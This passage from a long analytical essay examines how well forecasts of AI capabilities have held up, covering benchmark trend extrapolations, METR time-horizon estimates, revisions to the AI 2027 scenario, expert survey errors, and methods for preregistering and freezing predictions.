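Release date gave better forecasts than compute, but only when the method included a measure of ability. The backtest scored only frontier models, and there were few of them, so the gap between 8.2 and 9.5 could easily be noise.

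Pimpale and colleagues used release dates and Chatbot Arena ratings for their real forecasts because companies had mostly stopped publishing training compute, and because almost every frontier model had a rating while many lacked results on some benchmarks. However, a rating only measures a model relative to the others on the site, and that pool keeps changing.

They ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and on Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, and added the best public results. For RE-Bench they used scores for eight models from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. The best estimate for reaching 90% on Cybench was December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. The best estimate for matching the expert baseline on RE-Bench was also December 2026. All the intervals extended further after the best estimate than before it.

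Like the method of Ruan and colleagues, this one works only once some models score above the floor, so it can't forecast the sceptics' hardest case, a capability that no model yet shows. The SWE-bench forecast was about how scores would continue to rise.

### The forecasts for the start of 2026

Pimpale and colleagues also predicted scores for January 2026, which can usefully be compared with predictions from a survey. For *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) asked people to predict the best score on each of five benchmarks by the end of 2025, and collected 421 responses between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI, which later analysed the results, describes the respondents as fairly junior. Some professional or academic experience in AI was reported by 73% of them, mostly five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to be better and cheaper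 than human workers at every task by 2030.

| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues, January 2026 | Survey median, end of 2025 | Best score by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (1 = expert baseline) | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | – | 40% | 40.7% |

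The trend method missed by 6 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 16 on Cybench. Its typical error was about 12 points, not much worse than the 9.5 in the backtest. Although it rests on only two outcomes, this result is respectable because the forecast reached eleven months ahead, while some backtest periods lasted only two months, and because the backtest used conventional question-and-answer benchmarks, not agents.

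The RE-Bench forecast looks much worse. It was 0.40 below the outcome, which is 24% of the scale if scores level off at 1.67, as Pimpale and colleagues assumed. However, they predicted the score with little elicitation and warned that their forecast was probably too conservative, while the outcome is the best reported result. The outcome also covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks. The survey respondents, who were predicting the best result, were almost exactly right.

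A forecast of no change would have been far worse. The best scores in the survey materials were 55% on SWE-bench Verified and 35% on Cybench, so that forecast would have been too low by 26 and 47 points, respectively. The trend method and the survey respondents both predicted most of the progress on Cybench and somewhat overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified.

For a forecast of when a capability will arrive, the error in time matters more than the error in percentage points. The January predictions and the predicted dates for reaching 90% roughly show how steep the fitted curves were. On those curves, models should have reached 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified about three months earlier than they did, and 82% on Cybench about six months later than they did. Errors of that size would be small enough for most planning.

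The SWE-bench forecast also shows how much one release can matter. At the end of 2025, progress was about three months behind the forecast, which would have put the 90% mark in June 2026. Then Claude Mythos Preview jumped past 90% in early April, so the original estimate of March was almost right. The smooth trend gave a good estimate of the date even though the frontier reached 90% in a jump, but its accuracy was partly luck.

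#### Why the survey and the trend method agreed

The survey respondents and the trend method both overestimated performance on SWE-bench Verified and underestimated it on Cybench, by similar amounts, so averaging the two forecasts would have helped very little. People who make dated forecasts mostly look at the same leaderboards and recent releases, which makes agreement between them weaker evidence than it seems.

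Epoch AI read the reasons that a few dozen respondents gave for their forecasts. On Cybench, some respondents relied on how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the trend. Others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test. The 35% baseline was also out of date, since a government institute had already measured 45%. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents pointed out that companies were competing specifically on this benchmark and that scores tend to rise fast in the middle of an S-curve. Epoch AI considers these arguments broadly right and finds it slightly puzzling that scores didn't end up closer to 90%.

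The median forecast for FrontierMath was so accurate partly by accident. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score rose from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast from before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result and the median from after it was about 10% too high, so the combined median was almost exactly right. Respondents who had seen only the 2% score did much worse than those who answered later. They were in much the same position as a forecaster whose models all score near the bottom of a benchmark's scale.

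Respondents could also give 80% intervals. The share that contained the outcome ranged from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified, so the intervals were about the right width on average. Since everyone was predicting the same five numbers, these results provide much less evidence than several hundred separate forecasts would.

People's expectations for AI over the next fifteen years appear to be a poor guide to how well they will forecast the next year. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted faster progress on the benchmarks than other forecasters did, but they were no more accurate. Epoch AI found that those who expected such machines later were slightly more accurate, but the difference was well within what chance could produce.

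### Time horizons

Benchmarks with a maximum score stop being useful once models get close to that score. METR's time horizon avoids this problem in principle, because it measures difficulty by how long a task takes a person. In the procedure described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take when they succeed. For each AI model, METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success on a task to the time people took. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. A two-hour horizon means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, not that it can work by itself for two hours.

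The best horizon has grown exponentially since 2019, which makes it a natural basis for dated forecasts. The growth rate depends on the period and the tasks, though. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but its estimate since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Over a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 4.6 if it doubles every 165 days and 6.9 if it doubles every 131.

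In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes having to make this choice in a forecast. On 14 January 2026, Cotra, who came third out of the 421 survey respondents, predicted what the best 50% horizon would be at the end of the year. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and Cotra raised this to 24 in case the faster recent trend continued. The forecast's 20th percentile was 15 hours and its 80th was 40.

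Seven weeks later, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and the model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours in at least some attempts. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

The original forecast has held up better so far. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. That is close to Cotra's January median and far below the March guess. But the March guess was about tasks like those in the old set, and the two sets probably aren't on the same scale. Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, a five-hour horizon in November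 2025 would have grown to about 50 hours a year later, which is outside Cotra's range.

METR couldn't have settled the question with the old tasks. From May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and Cotra's median and 80th percentile were both above that. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which covers all three of Cotra's percentiles. A forecast of this kind can go unresolved because models improve faster than researchers can write harder tests.

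#### How much the measurement matters

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend after allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were less stable. If the people METR hired were systematically faster or slower than typical experts, by about as much as individuals differ from each other, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. An error of up to that size in METR's 27-hour estimate would put the true figure between 12 and 62 hours, so Cotra's forecast could have been too high, about right or too low.

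This is less of a problem for dates. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 moves the date when models reach a given horizon by just over four months. Fast exponential growth turns large errors in the level into small errors in the date, which is one of the better arguments for this kind of forecast. With pretraining loss, by contrast, a small error in the loss becomes a large error in compute.

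The argument depends on the growth staying exponential. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in earlier horizons may reflect this. Outside that range, the usual assumption held fairly well, which is mildly reassuring for forecasts that start from today's longer horizons. But the analysis can't show what happens on tasks longer than those in the data.

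Faster trends have also led people to expect too much progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote that there had been fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, perhaps reaching an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

Some forecasters predict a whole sequence of developments. The best-known example is AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI companies automate coding and then AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the pace of actual progress with the pace in their own scenario. They estimated that overall progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and in July 2026 they raised this to about 75%. At 65%, a development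 that the scenario placed a year after its starting point would take about 18 months, and at 75% it would take about 16 months.

The 65% depends on some debatable choices. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, and the median of individual predictions was 84%. Progress on METR's 80% time horizon was 104% as fast as the forecasters' model implied, but only 66% as fast as in their published graph, which contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo had an interest in these choices because they were grading their own forecasts, but they used a less flattering average than they could have.

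SWE-bench Verified was one of the slower areas. AI 2027 predicted that models would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the best score then was 74.5%. Scores passed 85% between the end of 2025 and April 2026, at least six months late. OpenAI's revenue, however, was slightly ahead of the scenario. A scenario this aggressive could have been off by far more, and with progress at 65% to 75% of the predicted pace, its direction and rough timing were still useful over the first year. Its most important predictions, which are about 2027, remain untested.

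The group's later forecasts have changed a lot. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved it from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because Kokotajlo had cut the estimated doubling time of METR's horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and partly because Kokotajlo now thought an AI would need an 80% horizon of one year to automate coding, instead of three. Lowering that requirement brings the date forward by about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months, even if the trend stays the same. Extrapolating a measure precisely doesn't help much if nobody knows what value of it corresponds to the capability.

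The next large revision came from a different kind of evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, this had a chance of under 4% even in their most aggressive model. They now all expect an AI system that outperforms the best human researchers to arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

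Good forecasters change their forecasts in response to evidence, and a large change isn't a fault in itself. But events given a probability of under 4% should rarely happen, so the earlier distribution was probably too narrow. Lifland and colleagues discuss why their model was wrong. Outsiders also can't check the new evidence properly, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

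### Expert judgement without a trend

Experts have done much worse on capabilities with no series of scores to extend. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters when a language model would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The median respondent expected this after 2030. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 could match a group of top virologists.

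Models seem to have reached this level after the experts made their forecasts, though the failure would have been even more striking if they had already reached it. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that models achieved some of the capabilities in the months after the survey. The experts were still wrong by at least five years about something only months away. The error could have had serious consequences, because the median expert thought this capability would raise the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5%.

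The forecast was difficult partly because nobody had yet measured the threshold, the score of a team of virologists. The researchers compared models with such teams only after seeing how much the experts thought the result would matter, so a respondent who wanted to extend a trend would have had no human score to extend it to. But the experts also seem to have underestimated the models in general. Most thought the capabilities in the survey were likely to arrive between 2030 and 2040, and a second one, strong performance on long questions about biological threats, had probably arrived by the time the institute published its results.

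Forecasts about mathematics were even less accurate. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median date for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Todd's own estimate of a 7% chance by the end of 2027 was also far too low, partly because Todd had expected a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and doing new mathematics.

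Todd also looked at forecasts from a panel that included experts, superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and members of the public. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, it typically took six to 18 months.

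Having more information didn't always help. In August 2025, Todd predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. But respondents to the earlier survey had correctly predicted 40% by the end of 2025. By September 2026 the score was 94%, close to the 97% Todd had expected for 2030. Todd attributes part of the error to treating score gains as additive. On an exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

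### Are forecasters always too slow?

The older record is less one-sided than these results, which suggest correcting expert forecasts by moving them earlier. About six years after 352 AI researchers dated 32 milestones in a survey, Asterisk magazine's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their overall performance to be "just right". An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that forecasters in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated other measures, such as growth in computing power. Moving every forecast towards faster progress would have made the forecasts of those other measures worse.

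The forecasts that can be scored so far are also a biased sample. If something forecast for 2030 has already happened by 2026, we know the forecast was too slow, but we can't yet show that any forecast for 2030 was too fast. Any list of long-range forecasts with known outcomes will therefore contain too many that were too slow. Questions about a fixed date avoid this bias because they are all settled on that date, whatever happens. On the five benchmark questions in the 2025 survey, the median forecast was clearly too low twice, too high once and very close twice. That is some evidence that forecasters underestimate progress, but much weaker evidence than the errors on biology and mathematics would suggest.

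The same bias affects a test of AI models as forecasters. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked six language models about scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. No model scored above 52.6% on whether an advance would happen, while always answering "no" would have scored 57%. When asked for dates, the models guessed 5 to 36 months too late on average. Every advance with a date to predict had happened by March 2026, so there was much more room to guess too late than too early. The yes-or-no results don't have this problem, and they give little reason to replace human forecasters with these models. However, the questions cover science in general, and most had no published trend to extend.

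### Benchmark dates and real work

A dated forecast can be right about a benchmark and still mislead people about what models can do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons at an 80% success rate with data from inside AI companies. The horizon implied by benchmarks was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found on its own research tasks, and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful, because METR had not measured the benchmark horizons directly and Naam estimated them from a general index of capability. But a gap of this kind is plausible, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR says models do worse on messier work.

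METR's newer tests support the same conclusion. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can use automatic checks to train models on coding and mathematics, but judgement is harder to check, which makes it harder to train.

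How much this matters for dates depends on whether performance on real work grows as fast as performance on benchmarks. METR has found similar exponential trends in several other fields, though at different levels. If real work follows the same trend with a horizon 33 times shorter, it is about five doublings behind, or 18 months at the current rate, and a forecaster could add that delay to the benchmark date. Naam thinks that delay would be too short, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend did. Four months of data from one company isn't enough to settle this, but if the difference persists, the delay between reaching a given horizon on benchmarks and reaching it on real work will keep growing.

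## What makes a prediction frozen

A prediction is frozen when the forecaster fixes its content, the definition of the event and the scoring rule before the outcome data exist. A forecaster who leaves any of these open until the results are in can often find a reading of the forecast that makes it right.

Even honest researchers have a lot of room to choose what to predict and how to score it. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to predict how widely social-media posts would spread. The researchers were close to 100% accurate when they predicted whether a post would get at least ten re-posts, but they explained only about 35% of the variation when they used the same data to predict the number of re-posts. The first result sounds better mainly because few posts ever reach ten, so "no" is nearly always correct. Similarly,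 a forecaster who says "not yet" about a rare capability will be right almost every month.

### Seven choices to fix

Suppose someone forecasts that some model will score 80% on a 200-question test by the end of June. By then the best public model has answered 152 questions correctly (76%), so the forecast has missed. The table shows how each choice the forecast left open could still allow it to be counted as correct.

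| Choice left open | How the miss becomes a hit |
|---|---|
| Event criterion | The forecast mentioned only "tests of this kind", and the best score on a similar, easier test is 83% |
| Eligible models | A company reports 81% for a model it hasn't released |
| Elicitation | The best model scores 84% if it gets five attempts at each question |
| Fitted constants | The forecaster refits the curve to the spring's results and presents the new date, September, as the method's prediction |
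| Exclusions | Twelve questions caused technical errors, and 152 out of the other 188 is 81% |
| Scoring rule | The forecaster decides that anything within five points counts |
| Who decides | The forecaster judges that models have reached the level in practice |

There is a reasonable argument for most of these moves, which is why the forecaster has to choose in advance.

Some of Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show the same problems. In addition to the time horizon forecast, Cotra gave AI about a 20% chance of writing, from scratch, a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference by the end of the year. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people doubted that the agents could explain the work well enough to write the paper. On the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra called the result ambiguous but "beaten in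 spirit", because the forecast had mostly been about the mathematics. This interpretation at least counted against Cotra's original forecast.

The original post on Planned Obsolescence also set only a rough limit on computing costs. In unclear cases, computing could cost about as much as paying a person to do the same task. For hard-to-test tasks, Cotra planned to rely on friends who understand current AI. Two AI models that helped with the scoring disagreed about one task, organising a child's birthday party. Cotra left the result unclear, partly because agents might manage it if someone spent more on computing than the party is worth. An exact limit would have made it clearer whether such an attempt counted.

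Written criteria can also change. In January, the target for the video game Slay the Spire 2 was a win rate comparable to a top player's. In the August post, the target was the win rate of a top player with 50 hours of practice, which is probably easier to reach. AI agents were well below both levels, so the change made no difference.

A forecaster has to freeze fitted constants separately, because they don't exist until the model is fitted. Hofman and colleagues suggest registering in two steps. Researchers fix the question, the data and the measure of success before they train anything, then fix the finished model before they open the test data. An onset forecaster could likewise choose the event and the scoring rule before fitting the curve, then publish the constants before the next AI model comes out.

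### How strong the record is

A private record is the weakest way to freeze a prediction. OpenAI recorded its forecast of GPT-4's coding performance before training ended but published it with the result, so readers have to trust the company about the date.

Private forecasts like this may become more common. The EU has a voluntary code of practice that developers of general-purpose AI can follow to meet their legal obligations. Its safety and security chapter is for providers of the most advanced models, according to a statement by the chairs on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Under that chapter, developers write a framework that includes an estimate of when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have reached. A template from METR (2025), based mainly on the chapter, has a section called "Estimated timelines to higher tiers". But developers need to publish only summaries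 of these frameworks, and only where doing so helps to assess or reduce risk. A developer can therefore comply by showing its estimate only to the regulator.

A public document is better, as long as someone else keeps the old versions. The owner of a web page can edit it without leaving a record, but a preprint server stores each version of a paper with its date.

Forecasters who want to keep a prediction secret for a while can publish its hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file. Changing even a comma in the file produces a different hash, so when the forecaster later releases the file, anyone can check that it matches. But a hash has no date in it, so someone could write a prediction after the event, calculate the hash and claim to have done so a year earlier. To show that the file existed by a certain date, the forecaster has to post the hash publicly, on a known date.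 A forecaster could still publish twelve hashes, one for each month of the year, and later reveal only the file that names the right month.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) froze and hashed the protocol for *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes* on their own computers before the final test, and they acknowledge that no third party can confirm when they did so. They also disclose 44 amendments, many prompted by results from the development data. They added one of their three hypotheses after seeing a promising early result. A hash of the final protocol would not have revealed these changes.

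Howe used a public commit history. Git, the system most programmers use to track changes to files, stores each change as a commit that includes a hash of the previous one, so nobody can alter an early commit without changing all the later ones. However, Git takes the date from the author's own computer, and the owner of a repository can replace its whole history. The record is therefore much more convincing if other people copied it at the time. Howe acknowledges that no third party registered the predictions.

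Registries such as AsPredicted and OSF put their own timestamp on each plan, so readers can check when a published plan was registered. But as Hofman and colleagues note, researchers can keep a plan private until they are ready to release it. Readers may therefore never see the plans that failed.

### Registering for the next model

The clearest example of a registered rule for future models comes from a study that aims to reduce p-hacking. Researchers who use a language model to label data can p-hack by changing the prompt until they get the result they want. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that researchers register the whole procedure and then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards.

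They followed their own advice and registered their experiment on AsPredicted on 25 March 2026. Eligible models were general-purpose conversational models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI available through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. They excluded small versions and special-purpose models, such as those for coding or images. If several models came out at once, the first one listed would count. If more than half of a model's answers were invalid, they would discard its results. They recommend criteria precise enough for an outsider to decide whether any new release qualifies.

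The experiment used two tasks with no effect to find. In one, models judged whether a person or AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, they compared food logs from two consecutive days and chose the day with fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories about half the time. Thomas and colleagues tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings, and counted a false finding if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

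The first eligible model was Grok 4.20, released six days after registration. Only one of the seven false findings that appeared with the previous model, GPT 5.4, appeared again with Grok 4.20. Thomas and colleagues then tested five later models, which they treated as exploratory. Across all 20 models in the study, about 73% of false findings disappeared with the next model on each task.

Much of this probably happens because lucky results often don't repeat. A model that guessed at random on 100 pairs of food logs would choose the second day at least 53 times in about 31% of tests. A false finding produced by chance would therefore disappear about 69% of the time, which is close to what the study found. Protection against lucky results is still useful, but it doesn't remove a lasting bias. A prompt containing a few examples produced a false finding about calories with eight of the 17 models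 that gave usable results, including the first three released after registration.

Even this careful registration left open which model would serve as the previous one. The main result used GPT 5.4, which came out shortly before the registration and wasn't on its list of earlier models. Using GPT 5.3, the next most recent, would have given five false findings, none of which appeared again with Grok 4.20. Choosing GPT 5.4 therefore made the researchers' protocol look slightly worse.

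Thomas and colleagues write that the later models did not exist when they registered their predictions, but xAI almost certainly had a version of Grok 4.20 by then, since it came out within a week. This doesn't matter for outside researchers, who couldn't test it, but it would be a serious problem if xAI were forecasting its own models, because its staff might already know the answer. A company should freeze forecasts about its own models before training starts, or at least before anyone runs the relevant test.

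The average wait for the next model was 14.5 days during the study. An onset forecast usually takes longer to check. The next model can show whether the capability has arrived yet, but a forecast that it will arrive in a certain month needs a rule covering every eligible model up to that month.

### Freezing a curve

Ruan and colleagues registered their forecasting curves in May 2024 by publishing the fitted constants and promising to check the curves against new models after four months. By 1 September they had collected 20 new models from eight families, including Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the largest open model in the set.

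The frozen curves accurately predicted the new models' scores on the four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. On school mathematics problems, Ruan and colleagues describe the forecasts as reasonable overall but "a bit off" for plain prompting, where the model answers without first reasoning step by step. Even those forecasts were better than ones based on compute. But the researchers hadn't specified how large an error would count as failure when they registered the curves, so nobody can say whether the "a bit off" forecasts succeeded or failed. They also revised the paper in July 2024 to fix a minor issue, which slightly changed some numbers, so the strictest check would use the constants from May.

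These results show that a relationship held, but they don't show that anyone predicted a date. To use the curves, a forecaster needs a new model's scores on ordinary benchmarks, which aren't available until the model is released, so the curves can't be used to predict when a model strong enough for the task will appear.

Some of the later tests used newly fitted curves. Ruan and colleagues extended the method to GPQA (science questions), MATH (competition problems) and BBH (a set of difficult reasoning tasks), three harder benchmarks. They chose benchmarks on which some models already scored above a trivial level and which weren't too easy to predict, and they set a separate compute limit for each. They also refitted the curves for three of the emergent tasks with different compute limits before comparing them with Llama 3.1's results. These are useful held-out tests, but the researchers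 made these choices after the new models had come out.

### What changed in the 2025 survey

The AI Digest survey by Binksmith and colleagues shows that the meaning of a forecast can change even if nobody alters the numbers. The organisers updated the reference scores several weeks after opening the survey. On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents reasoned from a best score of 55% and others from the score of about 72% that OpenAI announced for o3. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 respondents before that announcement and 275 after it. The published median combines the two groups, although the second had more information and a shorter period to forecast.

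The organisers did not accept the 72% as a valid score, because o3 had five attempts at each problem and their rules allowed only one. But Epoch AI lists it as the best score after the announcement.

The tests and results also changed. OSWorld's developers replaced or altered most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the forecast period. Epoch AI first reported the year's best score as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. Since the median forecast was 60%, the correction doubled the error from 6.3 points to 12.6. On Cybench, the best result covered 39 of the 40 tasks. The model solved 32 of them, which is 82%, or 80% if the missing task counts as a failure.

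The largest changes affected questions about OpenAI's risk ratings. Respondents had estimated the chance that OpenAI would give one of its models a higher rating in each of four categories. In April 2025, OpenAI abolished the category for persuasion, so that question never got an answer. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected the question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to be ruled ambiguous too, because OpenAI now measured these risks differently. Epoch AI's final table lists the answer as "Yes". Because the median respondent had put the chance at 30%, the survey recorded an underestimate of a serious risk instead of no result.

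| Forecast | Record | Fixed in advance | Left open or changed later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's coding performance | Private until OpenAI published the result | Predictions for groups of problems | Outsiders can't verify the date |
| Ruan and colleagues | Public paper | Equations and constants | No error that would count as failure |
| Howe's blind tests | Public commit history | Alarm, interval, event and pass mark (seven of ten runs) | No third-party date |
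| AI Digest survey | Public questions, with answers held by the organisers | Each respondent's numbers | Reference scores, one abolished category and one corrected result |

Howe's blind tests are the best specified of the four.

### When a frozen rule breaks

Freezing a rule doesn't fix its flaws. For the public Pythia models, Howe had defined onset as the point at which a model's copying ability reached 50% of its highest value in that run. Suppose this ability, measured as the model's advantage on repeated text, jumps from zero to 10 nats after 2 billion tokens and stays there. Half the maximum is 5 nats, so onset comes at 2 billion tokens. If one anomalous measurement at 60 billion tokens then shows 24 nats, half the maximum becomes 12, and onset moves to 60 billion tokens. The model's behaviour at 2 billion tokens hasn't changed, but a forecast that correctly put onset there would now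 be scored as 58 billion tokens too early.

An outlier of this kind made the rule fail in one of the Pythia sets, and the fixed threshold of 2 nats replaced it. The problem was foreseeable because a similar rule had already failed in Howe's grokking experiments.

Changing the threshold was reasonable, because a rule that dates onset long after a model has learned to copy is wrong whether or not it helps the forecaster. But Howe had already seen the Pythia data, so the results for those models under the new threshold did not test a frozen prediction. Later tests on the OLMo models and on new training runs did, because Howe fixed the threshold before seeing their data. Howe also repaired the proportional rule for the gap between alarm and onset, froze it again and ran a new test.

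A forecaster who repairs a rule should also publish the result under the original wording. Lin and colleagues did something similar when they narrowed a rule about which periods to exclude and kept the original version as an additional check. They had also frozen a rule for how they would word their conclusions. Following it, they attributed a small improvement in the final test mainly to better-adjusted probabilities, then added that a later analysis couldn't confirm this.

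Repairs deserve much more suspicion if the only thing wrong with the old rule is that the forecast failed under it.

### Conditions that never occur

Some forecasts apply only if something else happens first. The APPS forecast by Snell and colleagues, for example, is about a larger model trained on Llama 2's data. If nobody trains such a model, the forecast will never be right or wrong. The survey question on persuasion also had a hidden condition, because it depended on OpenAI continuing to rate that risk.

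Forecasts like these should count as neither hits nor misses, but they can still distort a forecaster's record. Suppose a forecaster gets five of ten conditional forecasts right. If the conditions are vague enough for the forecaster to cancel four of the misses, the record improves to five out of six. A forecaster also risks very little by attaching a bold prediction to an unlikely condition.

Someone other than the forecaster should therefore decide whether the condition has been met, ideally before anyone knows whether the predicted event happened. An expiry date also helps, because it stops a forecast from staying open forever. Forecasters should report how many of their forecasts lapsed.

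Planning for a missing condition is sometimes possible. The survey's organisers could have named a panel to judge OpenAI's models against the old definition of persuasion risk if the company stopped using it. The panel's verdict would have been more subjective than an official rating, but respondents would have known about this arrangement before they answered.

### A minimum standard

At a minimum, a forecaster should publish a dated text that someone else keeps and that lets an outsider calculate and score the prediction without the forecaster's help. The text should settle all seven choices and say when the forecast expires. Before publishing, the forecaster could give two people the text and some made-up results, including some from an unreleased model and some from a test with missing questions. If the two disagree about whether the forecast came true, the wording needs more work.

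None of the four forecasts in the table fully meets this standard. Meeting it would take very little effort, since registration is simple and most of the work is thinking through awkward cases.

We may learn little even from a perfectly frozen forecast. Lin and colleagues used their final test data only once, but the data contained just five price spikes on three days, too few to show whether their method worked. A forecaster can also freeze an interval so wide that it is almost certain to contain the outcome.

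Unpublished failures are harder to deal with. Suppose 50 teams each register a forecast with a 10% chance of coming true by luck. About five will succeed, and if only those five publish, readers will see a perfect record. Registries could reduce this problem by releasing every plan after a fixed period. Forecasters can also list their own failures, as Howe does. Howe's list includes four cases in which the results met a condition set in advance for abandoning a claim. A public history helps others check such a list for omissions, but they can't find a forecast that its author never made public.

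Companies that forecast the release of their own models can also bring a release forward or delay it to match the forecast, and no registry can prevent that.

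## What held-out validation can show

A frozen prediction can take months or years to check. Held-out validation is much faster, because the outcomes already exist. If two conditions hold, success on held-out data is good evidence that a forecast would have worked. The held-out cases must differ from the fitted ones in the ways that future models will differ from today's. The researchers must also choose the tasks, equations and thresholds without using what they know about the held-out cases. Few tests of onset forecasts meet both.

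### Five kinds of split

| What researchers hold out | What success supports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New seeds | The method works on another run of the same model | Howe's 15 held-out runs |
| New configurations | It survives the particular changes in size, data or settings that the test covered | Howe's wider model and second artificial language |
| New model families | It works on models with a different design or developer | NeuNeu's forecasts for unfamiliar families |
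| Later dates | It would have worked over a particular stretch of the past | The backtest by Pimpale and colleagues |
| New capabilities | It works on a skill that played no part in designing it | Howe's two grokking tasks |

The splits lower in the table are usually harder, but difficulty depends more on how much the held-out cases differ from those used to fit the forecast than on the type of split. Howe's fixed gap between alarm and onset held for a wider model and a new language, but it would have failed if the learning rate had been halved. A date split can also be easy if most of the newer models are slight updates of older ones.

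Splitting models by release date comes closest to real forecasting, because newer models differ from older ones in many ways at once. But there is only one history to test on. A method that extends straight lines will pass any backtest over a period of steady progress, whether or not it would stay accurate if the pace changed.

Tests on new capabilities are the rarest. Snell and colleagues used the same equations for four benchmarks but fitted the constants to each one separately. Their results support the claim that one type of curve suits several tasks, but they don't show that constants fitted to one task can predict when models will start to succeed at another.

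### Thresholds that did not transfer

Howe used 466 grokking runs to test whether alarm thresholds fitted on one task would work on another. Some networks learned modular arithmetic (as on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2), and others learned to recognise handwritten digits. Thresholds fitted on either task failed on the other.

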